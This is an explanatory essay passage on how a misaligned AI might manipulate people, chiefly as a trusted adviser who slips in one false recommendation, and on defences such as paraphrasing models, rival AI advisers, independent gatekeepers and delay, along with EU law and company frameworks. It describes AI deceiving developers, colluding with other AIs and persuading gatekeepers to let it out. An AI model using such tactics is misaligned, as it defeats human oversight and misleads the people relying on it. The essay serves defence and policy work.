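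Of the three ways an AI might get people to act for it, earning their trust seems the most likely, because it requires the least. An AI that could convince anyone would need an ability nobody has demonstrated. One with only a slight advantage would need many attempts, any of which might alert someone. A trusted adviser can succeed at the first attempt, with a claim that sounds ordinary. The post's conclusion is similarly limited: such an AI would probably get people to do slightly crazy things, such as dismissing a loyal aide, but probably wouldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

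Being able to refuse an argument gives little protection in this case. The widow can hang up on a stranger, and a gatekeeper knows that the AI is trying to get out. The politician could refuse too, but he has no sign that this is the day to do it. If he receives 40 recommendations a day, he gets about 10,000 in a working year. If only one of them is a lie, a few random checks will probably miss it. He does better to check the few that would be hard to reverse, such as a recommendation to dismiss an aide of many years.

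### Defences for the weaker party

Some defences weaken the persuader's hold on a listener, and others reduce what the persuader gains by convincing her.

Limits on length and speed belong to the first group. In the 2026 experiments, an AI that had to write short messages at a human pace lost its lead over trained debaters. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls such limits "artificial constraints", but a listener can impose them herself. She can even allow only yes or no as an answer and decide beforehand how she will respond to each. The AI's wording then can't sway her, although a false answer can still mislead her.

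Another proposal is to have a simpler model restate what the stronger one writes. This would remove much of the charm and any effect that depends on exact wording. The simpler model could also rephrase the user's messages, so that the stronger one learns less about her. But a faithful restatement would still contain any false claims and reflect any misleading choice of facts. The simpler model might also leave out a detail that would have exposed a lie. The proposal's author suggests testing it by training a strong model to steer a weaker one, but thinks the strong model would probably find tricks that work only on other models.

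Independent AI advisers could catch lies that a person would miss. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* recommends setting up AIs with conflicting goals so that they can expose one another, and advises governments against giving many copies of one system a large shared memory. As with debate, this works only if one adviser can find another's lie and gains by reporting it. That adviser also needs its own access to the evidence. The post warns that AIs with different goals might still collude, and that a politician who sees his advisers disagree might pick the one he likes better.

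Defences that reduce what the persuader gains don't require anyone to recognise manipulation. Under one proposal, an AI company would appoint a few people to talk to newly trained models and give these people no power to change anything else. A model that won one of them over would still gain no access. They would work in pairs, and another employee could withdraw a model within a minute.

Requiring several people to agree also helps, provided they judge separately. Suppose the 300 people from the earlier example are split into 150 pairs, and the AI has an independent 1 percent chance of convincing each person. If both members of a pair must agree, it succeeds with at least one pair only 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when one person is enough. But if each person it convinces has a 30 percent chance of persuading their partner, its chance rises to about 60 percent. People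 trust their colleagues, so the second person should decide before hearing the first one's reasons.

Delay gives critics time to respond and lets a listener's mood pass. Because most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months, a decision that can wait that long depends less on who spoke last. A trusted adviser's influence may not fade, since each new piece of good advice renews it. Delay is also harmful in an emergency, and a deceiver may try to invent one. The post's warning that cautious people will lose to faster rivals applies mainly to those who hesitate over everything. A politician who makes 10,000 decisions a year could wait a week over each of the ten most drastic ones and lose very little.

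### What companies and the law require

Burtell and Woodside judged an outright ban on persuasive AI impractical, because almost anything can persuade. The Thai government, for example, supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of improving people's opinion of Thailand. They also doubted that labelling AI would be enough, since a machine can persuade people who know it is a machine. A ban on false statements would be easier to enforce than a ban on misleading people, but it would still allow AI to mislead people by using true facts selectively.

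Laws written for advertisements may work poorly for AI assistants. US regulators don't act against boasts such as "the best product ever", presumably because customers expect them from advertisers. Burtell and Woodside point out that people may believe the same claims from an assistant they trust.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even if the company didn't intend to distort anyone's behaviour. This would plausibly cover an assistant that steers shoppers towards a scam. But enforcement depends on somebody noticing the manipulation,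 and many victims don't. The threat of a fine can deter companies, but not a misaligned AI that deceives its own developer.

AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the abilities that require extra safeguards. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. In April that year, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them, including limits on political campaigning.

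A threshold for persuasive ability makes sense if the danger comes from unusually convincing arguments. But it could miss an assistant that argues no better than a human adviser, even if a whole government has stopped checking its advice. To catch such a case, a company or regulator would have to measure how much people rely on a system and how often they would notice if it misled them.
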